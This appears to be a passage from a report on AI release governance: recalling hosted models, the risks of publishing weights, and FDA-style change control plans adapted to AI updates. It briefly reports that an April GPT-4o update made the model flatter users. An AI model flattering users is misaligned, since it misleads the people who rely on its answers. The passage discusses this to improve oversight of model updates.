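A developer can reverse a release only while it controls the system. Fable and Mythos run on computers that Anthropic or its business partners control, so the company can cut off access. It had to do so within days of launching the two version 5 models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the US government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access, and that the company disabled both models for everyone late on 12 June. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's 30 June announcement that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day.

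A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option. Anyone can download the weights, copy them and run the model on their own computer. The developer cannot delete those copies, repair them or see what people do with them. Users can also remove the filters and train the model further, so the model they use may behave differently from the one the developer tested.

The difference can be large even when most people cooperate. Suppose a fault causes £1 million of damage a day. A developer that withdraws a hosted model after four days limits the total to £4 million. If the weights are public and a tenth of the use continues for the rest of the year, the damage rises by another £36 million.

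OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at each stage, so it could withhold the next size but not take back those already released. A company can start more cautiously by hosting the model first and publishing the weights later. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* records that someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version became available, which ended the staged release early. Any plan that depends on being able to withdraw a model therefore needs to include protecting its weights from theft.

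Publishing a model's weights has benefits. Outside researchers can study the model closely, and people can adapt it to languages the developer neglected. Nobody can take the model away from its users, which Anthropic's customers might have valued in June 2026. For a model with little dangerous ability, these benefits can easily outweigh the developer's inability to recall it. For a more dangerous model, the developer has to be confident before publication that it will still meet the minimum after strangers modify it, because no later stage can correct a mistake.

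### Keeping the minimum through updates

A system that passed every stage can still get worse with its next update, as GPT-4o did. Repeating the whole assessment for each small change would be slow, but skipping it would leave users with a version nobody had properly checked. For medical devices, the FDA has a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the rules for AI.

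The maker of a device writes a predetermined change control plan before making the changes, and the FDA reviews it. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists its three parts: the changes the maker intends, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the maker can introduce the listed changes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a change requires a new submission.

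An invented plan for software like IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs, might contain these entries.

| Change | Covered by the plan? | What the maker has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the software on photographs from more clinics | Yes | Show at least 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in patients it has not used before |
| Accept photographs from a second camera | Yes | Meet the same two minimums with that camera alone |
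| Retrain the software, but miss either minimum | No | Keep the old version in use and repair the new one |
| Diagnose glaucoma as well | No | Apply for a new review |
| Let patients use it at home | No | Apply for a new review |

The minimums in the plan should stay fixed, so that small losses cannot add up from one update to the next. The maker also needs new patients for each attempt and a limit on the number of attempts. If each faulty version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a maker that tries 20 has a 64% chance of at least one passing.

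Such plans suit medical software because it has one purpose and its maker can list the likely changes. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would find it much harder to list them. OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, and the company thinks the combination may have caused the flattery. A plan for a chatbot would therefore have to require tests of the finished version as well as each change.

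The plan could still list the minimums that every version must meet and say which changes require a full assessment, such as new tools, a new group of users or a large rise in ability. GPT-4o's update would have passed under a plan that did not mention flattery. The developer should therefore add a minimum whenever users or testers find a new kind of fault, and apply it to every later version.
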